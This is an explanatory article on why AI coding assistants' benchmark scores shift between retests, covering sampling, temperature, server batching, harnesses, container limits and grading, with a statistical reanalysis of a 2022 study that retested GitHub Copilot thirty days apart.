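# Why AI coding assistants score differently when retested weeks later, and how to tell real change from noise

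## What a coding score depends on

An AI coding assistant, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that writes and edits software on instructions in ordinary language. Each assistant is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue a piece of text. Researchers and companies measure these assistants with benchmarks, which are sets of programming problems with an automatic check for each answer. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the published score is the percentage the assistant resolves.

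Anyone who repeats a coding benchmark a month later may well get a different score. The assistant may have become better or worse, its provider may have changed a setting, the tester may have upgraded some software and forgotten about it, or chance alone may have changed the score. A score depends on many things besides the model, and they are easiest to see by following one request from the prompt to the grade.

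### From prompt to score

A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces the model. Software uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This picking is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, though on real servers two outputs can still differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures. With the same weights and surrounding software, it solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

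An outsider can hold the weights fixed only by downloading a model whose weights are public. Testers of a commercial model have to rely on its name. Some names are snapshots, which are dated versions that do not change, and others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version (OpenAI's alias "gpt-5.6", for instance, leads to a model named gpt-5.6-sol). Testers also have little control over temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Testers can still set the effort level, which is roughly how much the model reasons before it answers. It is safer to set it explicitly, because the default can differ between versions.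 According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits it runs at medium effort on that model but ran at high effort on the older Claude Opus 5.

Most testers reach a commercial model over the internet, through servers they cannot inspect. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes sending the same science questions to several open models through different providers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off replies, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case the effort setting did not reach the model, which performed the same at all three levels.

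A limit on answer length can by itself greatly lower a score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one small model 1,319 mathematics problems and varied only the maximum number of tokens per answer. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. A program cut off partway fails for the same reason, though no one would test a coding assistant with a limit as low as 8 tokens. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model on the server. Pape and colleagues (2026, cited in Verma) changed only that software and found that one model's accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points across five products.

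The harness is the software that lets a model work on a codebase. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what it does at each step. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. It reads the model's reply as a final answer, a request to use a tool (open a file, run a command) or a malformed string. It carries out the tool requests, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long, and stops after some number of steps. Together, different choices at these steps can change the score. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A tester who writes the harness can keep it unchanged, but a tester using a commercial product may not be able to. Some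 of these products adjust the model's effort level in ways that the tester can neither see nor correct, as Epoch AI notes about the tools on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

The code then has to run, usually in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that used the same model, harness and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, under six allowances. The score was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous allowance than under the strictest. Under the strictest, the system shut down any container that exceeded its limit even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% with no cap. Raising the allowance up to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes,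 many of them in attempts that would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the assistant succeed with approaches that needed more resources, such as installing very large libraries. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure this.

The last step is grading. On SWE-bench Verified, a solution passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. But the tests themselves can be wrong about what they require. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. Grading alone can also change a score substantially. Verma reports that three rules for extracting the final answer from identical mathematics outputs gave accuracies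 from 54.59% to 90.37%.

| Link | What an outside tester can see | What an outside tester can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's name, or everything if the weights are public | A snapshot, where the provider offers one; a downloaded copy |
| Sampling | The settings sent with the request | Effort on many models, temperature on fewer |
| Provider's servers | Replies, errors and delays | Almost nothing |
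| Harness | All of an open one, parts of a commercial one | Their own completely; a product's version at best |
| Machine | Everything, if they run it | Memory, processors, time limits |
| Grading tests | Everything, if the tests are public or their own | Everything, by keeping a copy |

### Tasks, runs and the pass rate

A task is one programming problem with a fixed way of checking the answer, and an attempt is one try at one task. A run is one pass through the whole set of tasks with one attempt at each. Suppose that a tester has 10 tasks and does 3 runs on the same afternoon:

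| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | 2 of 3 |
| 6 | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |
| 7 | pass | fail | pass | 2 of 3 |
| 8 | fail | fail | pass | 1 of 3 |
| 9 and 10 (each) | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 3 |
| Score | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 |

The 30 attempts together make up one trial, which here means everything done on one occasion. Anthropic and many benchmarks instead use "trial" for a single attempt. For example, *DeltaSelect* (2026) mentions that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, meaning at least five attempts.

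The pass rate, often written pass@1, is the share of tasks that the assistant solves on a single attempt. Each run gives an estimate of it: 60%, 50% and 70%. Their average is a better one. If there are N tasks and m runs, and task i passes in c_i of the runs, then

pass@1 = (1/N) × (c_1/m + c_2/m + … + c_N/m),

which is the same as the mean of the run scores, as Bjarnason and colleagues point out. Here it comes to 18/30, or 60%. Many published figures nevertheless rest on one run.

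Real results look much like the invented ones. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which assistants try to make programs faster, the leading agent scored 34.61%, 32.74% and 40.18% in three rounds. The variation also tends to come from borderline tasks, like tasks 5 to 8 above. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test items. The model passed 15 items every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

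Responsiveness is the share of requests that return usable code, right or wrong. It needs its own number because a missing reply usually counts as a wrong answer. Suppose three of the twelve failed attempts in the table came back empty because a server was overloaded. Responsiveness was then 27 out of 30, or 90%, and 18 of the 27 usable answers passed, or about 67%. If the server answers every request a month later, and the extra answers pass at the same rate, the pass rate rises from 60% to 67% even though the model's code is no better. Refusals are easy to overlook in this count because, when Claude Opus 5.5 declines a request, the reply has the normal HTTP success status (200) and only a separate field marks it as a refusal.

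### Four explanations for a different score

Now suppose that the tester did a single run in March, with 7 tasks solved, and a single run in April, with 5.

Sampling noise, meaning differences between runs when nothing in the setup has changed, could account for the whole difference. Two of the runs in the table differ by exactly this much. A larger benchmark reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the model, harness and temperature.

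Or the model changed, because the provider put different weights behind the same name.

A score can also change because the service or the harness changed while the model's weights stayed the same. In April 2026 Anthropic changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A tester who relied on the default before and after the change tested two different setups.

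The remaining possibility is that the test changed, through different tasks or grading tests, a machine with less memory, or a shorter time limit. Professional evaluations change too. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic measured its own models on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a planning tool among the tools provided. It tested Claude 4 on all 500, without the planning tool and with reasoning turned off, then turned reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.6. The eleven extra tasks are a change to the test, while the tools and reasoning belong to the harness and its settings, so a line chart of these scores combines differences between the models with changes to the test, harness and settings.

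Written as a sum, the problem with two single scores is plain:

observed difference = effect of a changed model + effect of a changed service or harness + effect of a changed test + noise.

The two scores determine only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of values on the right would fit. Even if the scores are equal, something may have changed, because a stricter time limit can cancel out an improvement in the model. Adding the terms is also a simplification, because the same harness change can help one model much more than another.

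Repeating the runs reduces only one of the terms, the random variation between runs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. One configuration led by 0.054 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.300 on one of the tasks. When Jarmak then ran each configuration three times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference on that task disappeared. But if a provider updates its model between the two dates of a comparison, extra runs on the second date can't reveal the update. They only give a more exact average for the changed system.

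### What counts as a change in capability

Drift is a real change over time in how the tested system behaves, whatever the cause. It includes changes to the model itself, a new harness, or a lower default effort. People who report a falling score often say that the model has lost capability, which is accurate only when the model itself has changed. Otherwise, the model may still be able to do everything it did before once someone restores the old setting.

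Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for comparisons between two models in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. If one model scores 62 and the other 58 in the same harness, with the same environment, grading and budget, the tester may credit the gap to the models. If each model ran in a harness tuned for it, the tester is comparing two complete systems. The same reasoning applies to one model tested on two dates.

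*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) treats every reported result as a joint property of the model, the prompt, the harness and possibly the computing environment, which means nobody can measure a model on its own. Zhu and colleagues accept this and claim only that one model did better than another under a stated setup. In practice, this restriction is minor. To say that capability has changed, a tester has to keep the rest of the setup the same, or measure its effect, and report the setup.

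DeepSWE-preview gained 11 points at temperature 1.0. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as a genuine improvement in problem-solving, since some randomness lets the model find solutions it otherwise misses. The gain is real, but it came from a setting, so a tester who sees such a gain between two dates should check whether a setting changed before attributing it to a change in the weights.

### Who needs the answer

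Researchers who repeat a published study need to know whether a different result casts doubt on the original or only reflects changes to the system since then. They often cannot tell, because the original authors did not describe the harness in enough detail to rebuild it. Zhang and colleagues stress this problem.

In the weeks before April 16, 2026, users complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, and a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Some users suspected that Anthropic had cut the model back to save money or free computing power for other projects. Axios reported that Anthropic denied making any changes for the sake of other projects. Because the denial covered only that motive, it left open whether the assistant had become worse. A developer deciding whether to switch would have wanted to know that first,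 and then whether a different setting would restore the old performance.

Evaluators who track AI capabilities have the same problem with smaller score gaps. New models often lead old ones by two or three points, and companies use these leads to choose which model to deploy. Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about any leaderboard gap below 3 percentage points until both sides have documented and matched their setups.

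## An early example: GitHub Copilot tested twice, thirty days apart

GitHub Copilot was one of the first widely used AI coding assistants. GitHub offered it as a preview in 2021 and launched it for individual customers in June 2022. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. When a programmer typed a comment or the start of a function, Copilot suggested how to continue. Unlike current assistants, it did not run the code or correct its own errors.

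In *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022) gave Copilot the same 21 prompts twice, 30 days apart, and it did much worse the second time. The result is no guide to current assistants, but the paper reports every prompt's score from both tests, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and check how strongly the comparison supports a real change.

### The prompts and the measures

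The prompts came from a standard textbook, *Introduction to Algorithms*. Eight asked for sorting algorithms, four for parts of a binary search tree (a structure that keeps values in order), and five for operations on graphs (networks of linked nodes). The last four were about scheduling as many activities as possible without overlaps. The researchers rewrote the textbook's descriptions in their own words to make Copilot less likely to repeat a memorised answer. They also gave their files unrelated names, in case Copilot took a file name as a hint.

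Each trial consisted of three attempts per prompt, and Copilot returned up to ten suggestions per attempt. An attempt counted as answered if at least one suggestion contained real code. Sometimes Copilot only repeated the prompt or listed a few import statements.

The correct ratio is the percentage of suggestions in a trial that were correct. It resembles a pass rate, but it covers the whole list of suggestions instead of a single answer. To count as correct, a suggestion had to pass unit tests, and then two of the researchers read the code to check that it used the algorithm the prompt asked for. For example, they marked a function wrong if it called Python's built-in sort when the prompt asked for a bubble sort.

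Moradi Dakhel and colleagues also tested whether Copilot produced the same correct program again. Because two programs can differ only in their variable names, the researchers compared structure rather than text. They converted each program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram in which a loop, for example, is a branch with the loop's instructions below it. They removed the names and comments and scored the similarity of each pair of trees from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same structure.

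A prompt counted as reproduced across trials if at least one correct program from the first trial reappeared in the second with a similarity of 1. The rule within a trial was stricter and required the same program to appear in all three attempts. Both rules can miss programs that are the same for practical purposes. Two insertion sorts, for example, differed only in that one stored the list's length in a variable first and wrote a comparison the other way round. The paper therefore also gives the average similarity between correct programs.

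### Results for single prompts

| Prompt | Attempts answered (of 3), first → second trial | Correct suggestions, first → second trial | Correct program reproduced across trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 3 → 3 | 100% → 0% | not applicable |
| Heap sort | 1 → 3 | 0% → 9% | not applicable |
| In-order tree walk | 3 → 3 | 94% → 17% | yes |
| Breadth-first search | 3 → 3 | 100% → 100% | yes |
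| Finding reachable vertices | 3 → 3 | 60% → 100% | no |

Bubble sort is among the simplest algorithms in the book, but Copilot's success rate on it fell from 100% to 0%. Its success rate on bucket sort, another easy one, fell from 86% to 0%, and some of its bucket sort suggestions in the second trial called a quicksort function that did not exist. On heap sort, which is harder, Copilot improved slightly on both measures.

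An in-order tree walk lists the values in a search tree from smallest to largest. In the first trial, 94.12% of Copilot's suggestions were correct, which must be 16 out of 17, because no other fraction with 30 or fewer suggestions rounds to that figure. In the second trial, a sixth of the suggestions were correct, and these included a program with the same structure as one from the first trial. So Copilot could still write the right program, but did so less often.

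In both trials, Copilot scored 100% on breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point. The average similarity between correct programs from the two trials was only 0.45, so the code can change a lot while the score stays the same. Copilot's score for finding reachable vertices rose to 100%, but at least one solution in the first trial used the most efficient algorithm, and none in the second did.

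Even within a single trial, Copilot often gave different code for the same prompt. In the first trial, it produced at least one correct program for 18 prompts, but it repeated the same correct program in all three attempts for only 7 of them. Getting different code a month later is therefore not, by itself, a sign of drift.

### The totals

The paper gives averages for some groups of prompts but none for all 21. Recomputing them from the individual results gives a clearer picture:

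| Group | Attempts answered, first → second trial | Average correct over all prompts | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (8 prompts) | 20 → 23 of 24 | 45.0% → 17.4% | 51.4% → 34.8% |
| Search tree (4) | 12 → 10 of 12 | 81.9% → 54.8% | 81.9% → 54.8% |
| Graphs (5) | 13 → 14 of 15 | 74.3% → 40.0% | 74.3% → 100% |
| Scheduling (4) | 9 → 12 of 12 | 5.7% → 4.2% | none |
| All 21 | 54 → 59 of 63 | 51.5% → 27.4% | none |

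Copilot answered more often in the second trial, and the average share of correct suggestions fell by almost half.

The graph row shows how much the averaging method matters. In the second trial, Copilot gave no correct suggestions for three of the five graph prompts. The paper's average leaves those three out, and the other two both scored 100%. The summary therefore makes Copilot look perfect at graphs, even though its average over the same five prompts fell from 74% to 40%. The sorting averages have the same problem, since they cover seven prompts in the first trial and four in the second.

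Copilot returned code for thirteen prompts in all three attempts on both occasions. The average for those prompts fell from 64.6% to 40.8%, about the same drop as for the full set, so missing answers do not explain the fall.

The published table's caption gives bubble sort as an example of a prompt with no response in the second trial, but the cell for bubble sort records three responses. The paper's text agrees with the cell, since it counts seven of the eight sorting prompts as fully answered in that trial and merge sort is the exception. If the caption were right, the second trial would have 56 answered attempts instead of 59, still more than the first.

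### Could chance explain the fall?

A sign test gives a rough answer by counting only the direction of each change, not its size. If nothing had changed between the trials, a prompt whose score moved would be as likely to go up as down, like a coin toss. Here 12 scores fell, 3 rose and 6 stayed the same. Fifteen fair coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035), below the usual 5% threshold.

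That is some evidence of a real difference, but it depends on one doubtful cell. If the caption is right about bubble sort, and a tester leaves the prompt out because Copilot never answered it, the count becomes 11 down and 3 up, and p rises to 0.057, just above the 0.05 threshold.

A more serious problem is that the coin tosses were not independent. Outside the sorting group, the researchers had Copilot build on code it had already written, so a weak early answer could spoil later ones. This happened in the graph group, where Copilot assumed that nodes have whole numbers as names and the flaw carried over into everything built on that code. The graders accepted it because the programs worked in normal use. Because errors can cluster like this, the 21 prompts provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would. Counting each of the three linked groups as one result leaves 8 falls and 1 rise,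 with p at 0.039. But one of those falls is the scheduling group's, from 5.7% to 4.2%, and without it p is 0.07.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much Copilot's answers varied even without a thirty-day gap. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues gave it five assignments from a Python course, with five attempts at each, and describe no waiting period between attempts. The average share of correct suggestions was 32% in the first attempt and 44% in the fifth. On one assignment, the share dropped from 70% to 40% between consecutive attempts. Each of the two trials run thirty days apart pooled three attempts, so their averages should vary less than the results of single attempts.

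The fall is large enough that chance variation between attempts probably doesn't fully explain it, so Copilot most likely did perform worse on these prompts in the second test. This doesn't establish a lasting decline, because each test took place on only one date. An overloaded server or a temporary setting on either date could have affected many prompts at once, and the sign test can't distinguish such an effect from a lasting change. Testing on several dates in each period would have helped to separate the two.

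### Why the cause is unknown

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues name two possible reasons for the inconsistency: a language model's output naturally varies, and GitHub may have been updating Copilot's engine all along. Their experiment cannot distinguish between them. The paper doesn't give Copilot's version for either trial, so nobody can look up what GitHub released in between. Even a version number might not have been enough, because it would have identified the editor extension but not necessarily the model on the server.

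Users of the preview also could not see the default sampling settings, such as temperature, though they could override them, according to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), a study of Copilot's security. GitHub could therefore have changed a default without any tester noticing.

The grading is another possible cause, since people did part of it by hand. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for sorting, 0.83 for graphs and 1 for the other two groups. This measure corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. But on selection sort, one grader at first accepted only programs that followed the prompt's steps exactly, creating two lists named "sorted" and "unsorted". The other two researchers argued that some programs without those lists were still selection sorts, and the group decided to accept them. A judgement like this can change a prompt's score considerably,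 and the paper describes no step to keep the graders from knowing which trial a program came from. If the graders became stricter between the two trials, the scores would fall even if Copilot had not changed.

Testing a control model with fixed weights on the same prompts both times would have helped explain the drop. If its scores had also fallen, the test or the grading would have been the likely cause. Without a control, the drop could have come from any term in the previous section's sum (model, service, test or noise).

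### Copilot before and after known updates

Two later comparisons have an advantage over the 30-day experiment because GitHub is known to have changed Copilot between the tests. One compares security results. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* tested the 2021 preview on unfinished programs in which an obvious way of completing the code would create a well-known weakness, such as a password written into the program. In the 29 Python scenarios, 219 of 571 valid suggestions (38.35%) were vulnerable. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated those scenarios with a 2023 version and found 112 of 411 vulnerable (27.25%).

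Majdinasab and colleagues give the earlier figure as 36.54%, which seems to be a copying error. For one scenario, their table lists the original result as 1 vulnerable suggestion out of 22, but the original study reports 11 out of 21. Correcting this increases the improvement from 9 to 11 percentage points. Their introduction also gives a different new rate, 25.06%, which is the same 112 suggestions divided by 447.

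In February 2023, between the two tests, GitHub (2023) announced a new Codex model, a method that let Copilot use the code after the cursor as well as before it, and a filter to block insecure suggestions. The filter focused on hard-coded credentials, SQL injection (which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query) and path injection (which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder). If the filter worked, these three weaknesses should have improved most, and they did. Their combined rate fell from 45% to 21%, while the rate for all the others fell from 36% to 30%.

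Some of this improvement may come from a change in the test rather than from the filter. Both teams used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, but in different versions. The original study's custom searches for hard-coded credentials and for one of the two path-injection scenarios no longer worked in the newer version, so Majdinasab and colleagues used other searches. They found no vulnerable suggestions in any of the four affected scenarios, so the improvement was largest where the test had changed. Without those four scenarios, the overall rate fell from 38% to 31%.

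Other parts of the test changed as well. The original study removed duplicates by comparing the text of suggestions, while Majdinasab and colleagues compared syntax trees, which removes more of them. Removing duplicates this way, along with code that had syntax errors, left only one suggestion to grade in one scenario. In a scenario about storing passwords, vulnerable suggestions fell from 18 of 20 to none of 10. But most of the new suggestions contained errors and the graders marked them as not vulnerable, so the drop may not mean that Copilot's code became more secure.

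The overall percentage also combines improvements and declines. Nineteen scenarios improved, 9 got worse and 1 stayed the same, which gives p of about 0.09 on a sign test. For one weakness, the unsafe loading of data from untrusted sources, the vulnerable share rose from 29% to 61%. Copilot probably became somewhat safer on these scenarios overall. But GitHub announced the new model and the filter together, so even a perfectly repeated test could not have shown how much each contributed.

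The other comparison used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) compared Copilot versions 1.7.4421 and 1.70.8099. The share of problems with a fully correct answer rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. The share of answers that failed every test also rose, from 20.1% to 30.5%, because partly correct answers became much rarer. Whether the newer version was better depends on whether a programmer can use partly correct code as a starting point. The same study tested Amazon's CodeWhisperer in November 2022 and January 2023, but identified the versions only by date because Amazon did not specify them.

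Researchers still repeat fixed sets of security tasks, now mostly to compare one model with the next. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers more than 150 models and four types of weakness, with five tasks for each combination of weakness and programming language. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, concludes that newer models have not broken through what it calls a security ceiling. A series like this can show whether new models write safer code than old ones, whereas the 30-day experiment retested one product under the same name.

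## Measuring how far identical runs differ

Judging whether a drop like Copilot's is real requires knowing how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Some of that variation is deliberate, because the model picks tokens partly at random. The rest comes from rounding on the server and from the timing of the tools an agent uses, and it remains even when the temperature is set to 0.

### Sampling

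*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the probabilities a model computed for one token of an answer: 49.75% for "know", 43.91% for "have", 3.18% for "need", and less for some others. At temperature 1, the software samples from these probabilities unchanged, so it would write "know" in about half of all attempts and "have" in most of the others.

Any other temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 0.5 squares each probability, which after rescaling gives "know" about 56% and "have" about 44%. As T approaches 0, the probability of "know" approaches 100%.

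An answer contains hundreds or thousands of these choices, so two attempts soon diverge. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 in their own small harness, pairs of attempts at the same task typically first differed at the fifth token.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the output can change only if the probabilities change. Rounding changes them by tiny amounts from run to run.

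Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 that it can store is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues add three numbers in this format, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, in two different orders:

- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

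Sums in the 32-bit format FP32 can also depend on the order of addition, but the errors are far smaller, and in this example both orders give the same result. A model computes its probabilities from a huge number of such sums.

Researchers disagree about why the order would change from one request to the next. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this explanation for language models. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculations that produce a model's output normally avoid operations whose order depends on timing.

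The post attributes the differences to batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results at the end, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the service.

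The matrix test is good evidence against the common explanation, at least on an unchanged machine. It doesn't undermine the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the number and type of GPUs on purpose.

A tiny change in a token's probability usually doesn't change the output, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied, as in the list above. In one answer, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another answer to the same question, with the same text up to that point, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". At temperature 0, the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

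Thinking Machines measured how often this happens by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 diverged further at later points where the most likely tokens were nearly tied.

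Rounding can change the score on programming problems as well as the text of the answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems in three levels of difficulty, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In BF16, the text of every answer by the two reasoning models varied across the 12 combinations. The standard deviation of the scores, which is roughly their typical distance from the average, was between 0.4 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the level. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 9 points on a mathematics contest, but that contest has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by more than 3 points.

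Both teams offer a fix, and both fixes have a cost:

| Fix | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add in the same order for every batch size (Thinking Machines) | All 1,000 Feynman answers identical | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers from a smaller model |
| Compute in FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | Standard deviation on LiveCodeBench below 0.8 points | Twice the memory and twice the time of BF16 |
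| LayerCast: store weights in 16 bits, compute in FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | Nearly as stable as FP32 | 34% less memory than full FP32 |

Only whoever runs the server can apply them, so testers of a commercial service have to measure the noise instead of removing it.

### How one token becomes a different result

A changed word does little harm in an essay about Feynman, but it can decide whether an agent's attempt passes, because each of the agent's steps builds on the last.

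Bjarnason and colleagues compare two attempts by the open model Qwen3-32B at the same SWE-bench Verified task, both at temperature 0 and in the same harness. The task involves Paginator, a class in the Python web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, and asks for a change that lets programs loop over those pages directly. The first 93 tokens of the two attempts were identical. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

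The model computes each token from all the text before it, so the two attempts had different probabilities for every later token. The first attempt guessed the path of the relevant file and searched only there. The second searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code. The searches returned different text, so the attempts diverged further. The first attempt edited the right file but failed because it put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second attempt passed.

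Early splits like this one are normal. For DeepSWE-preview in the same harness, setting the temperature to 0 only moved the typical first difference from the 5th token to the 56th. That is still within the first 1% of an attempt, so the runs can diverge further over the remaining 99%.

Tools also add noise. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports on agents that built websites at temperature 0, and the logs show three ways in which timing and ordering changed what the agents saw. The web server was sometimes not ready when the agent first contacted it, so the agent received an error and tried to fix it. Some steps hit a time limit in one run and finished in another. Lists of files came back in different orders, so the agent edited different files first.

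The logs don't fully support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the variation came from the tools and not from the model. The agents reached their models through providers' servers, where batching can also change the output at temperature 0, and the researchers had no way to separate that effect from the effect of the tools.

### How large the differences are

The gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified come from the largest measurement for coding agents, by Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested 12 setups, combining three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each setup ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across setups, the standard deviation of the run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

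Scores were no steadier at temperature 0, though many testers expect them to be. Of the six combinations of model and harness, four had a larger standard deviation at temperature 0 than at the model's usual temperature, and two had the same. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance.

Older research found that temperature 0 did help somewhat. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times. At the default temperature of 1, for 48% to 76% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output. At temperature 0 the programs were more alike but not identical. The two findings are compatible because ChatGPT wrote a short program in a single reply, so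 delaying the first difference could keep much of the program the same. An agent's attempt is long enough for even a late difference to matter.

Commercial models from 2026 also vary, some much more than others. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, had models build 32 web applications and extend each one through a series of ten requests. After each request, an AI agent tested the application in a browser. The main score, called Grade, runs from 0 to 1. It takes into account that a user may give up after a bad result and never make the remaining requests. Seven commercial models went through the whole benchmark three times:

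| Model | Average Grade | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

These figures do not translate directly into a pass rate. Grade gives heavy weight to early mistakes. An application that is half right after the first request and perfect after the other nine gets 0.50, while one that is perfect after the first nine and half right after the last gets 0.95. Chance differences at the start of a project therefore move Grade more than they would a plain average. Some of the spread may also come from the AI grader, which agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample of 300 tests. Nukrai and colleagues point out that three runs give only a rough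 idea of a standard deviation, and they decline to rank Fable 5 above the open model Kimi K3, which scored 0.010 lower.

A team that uses an agent for one job can't average its results over many benchmark tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, using the single task of improving code that trains a model to predict flight delays. They combined three agents (called harnesses here) with two open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The score was the AUC of the resulting predictor, which is the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The starting code scored 0.7148.

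The average scores of the six pairings of agent and model lay within 0.0095 of each other, while the runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. So the choice of agent and model affected the score less than chance did. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model, using the average of three runs for each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of those runs.

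Nearly all of this spread came from differences in the code that the agents wrote, since retraining a predictor from the same code changed its AUC by about 0.0002. Some of the spread may reflect changes at the provider, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed each model's name but could not see which version the provider was serving. However, all 312 runs took place within two days, which left less time for such changes.

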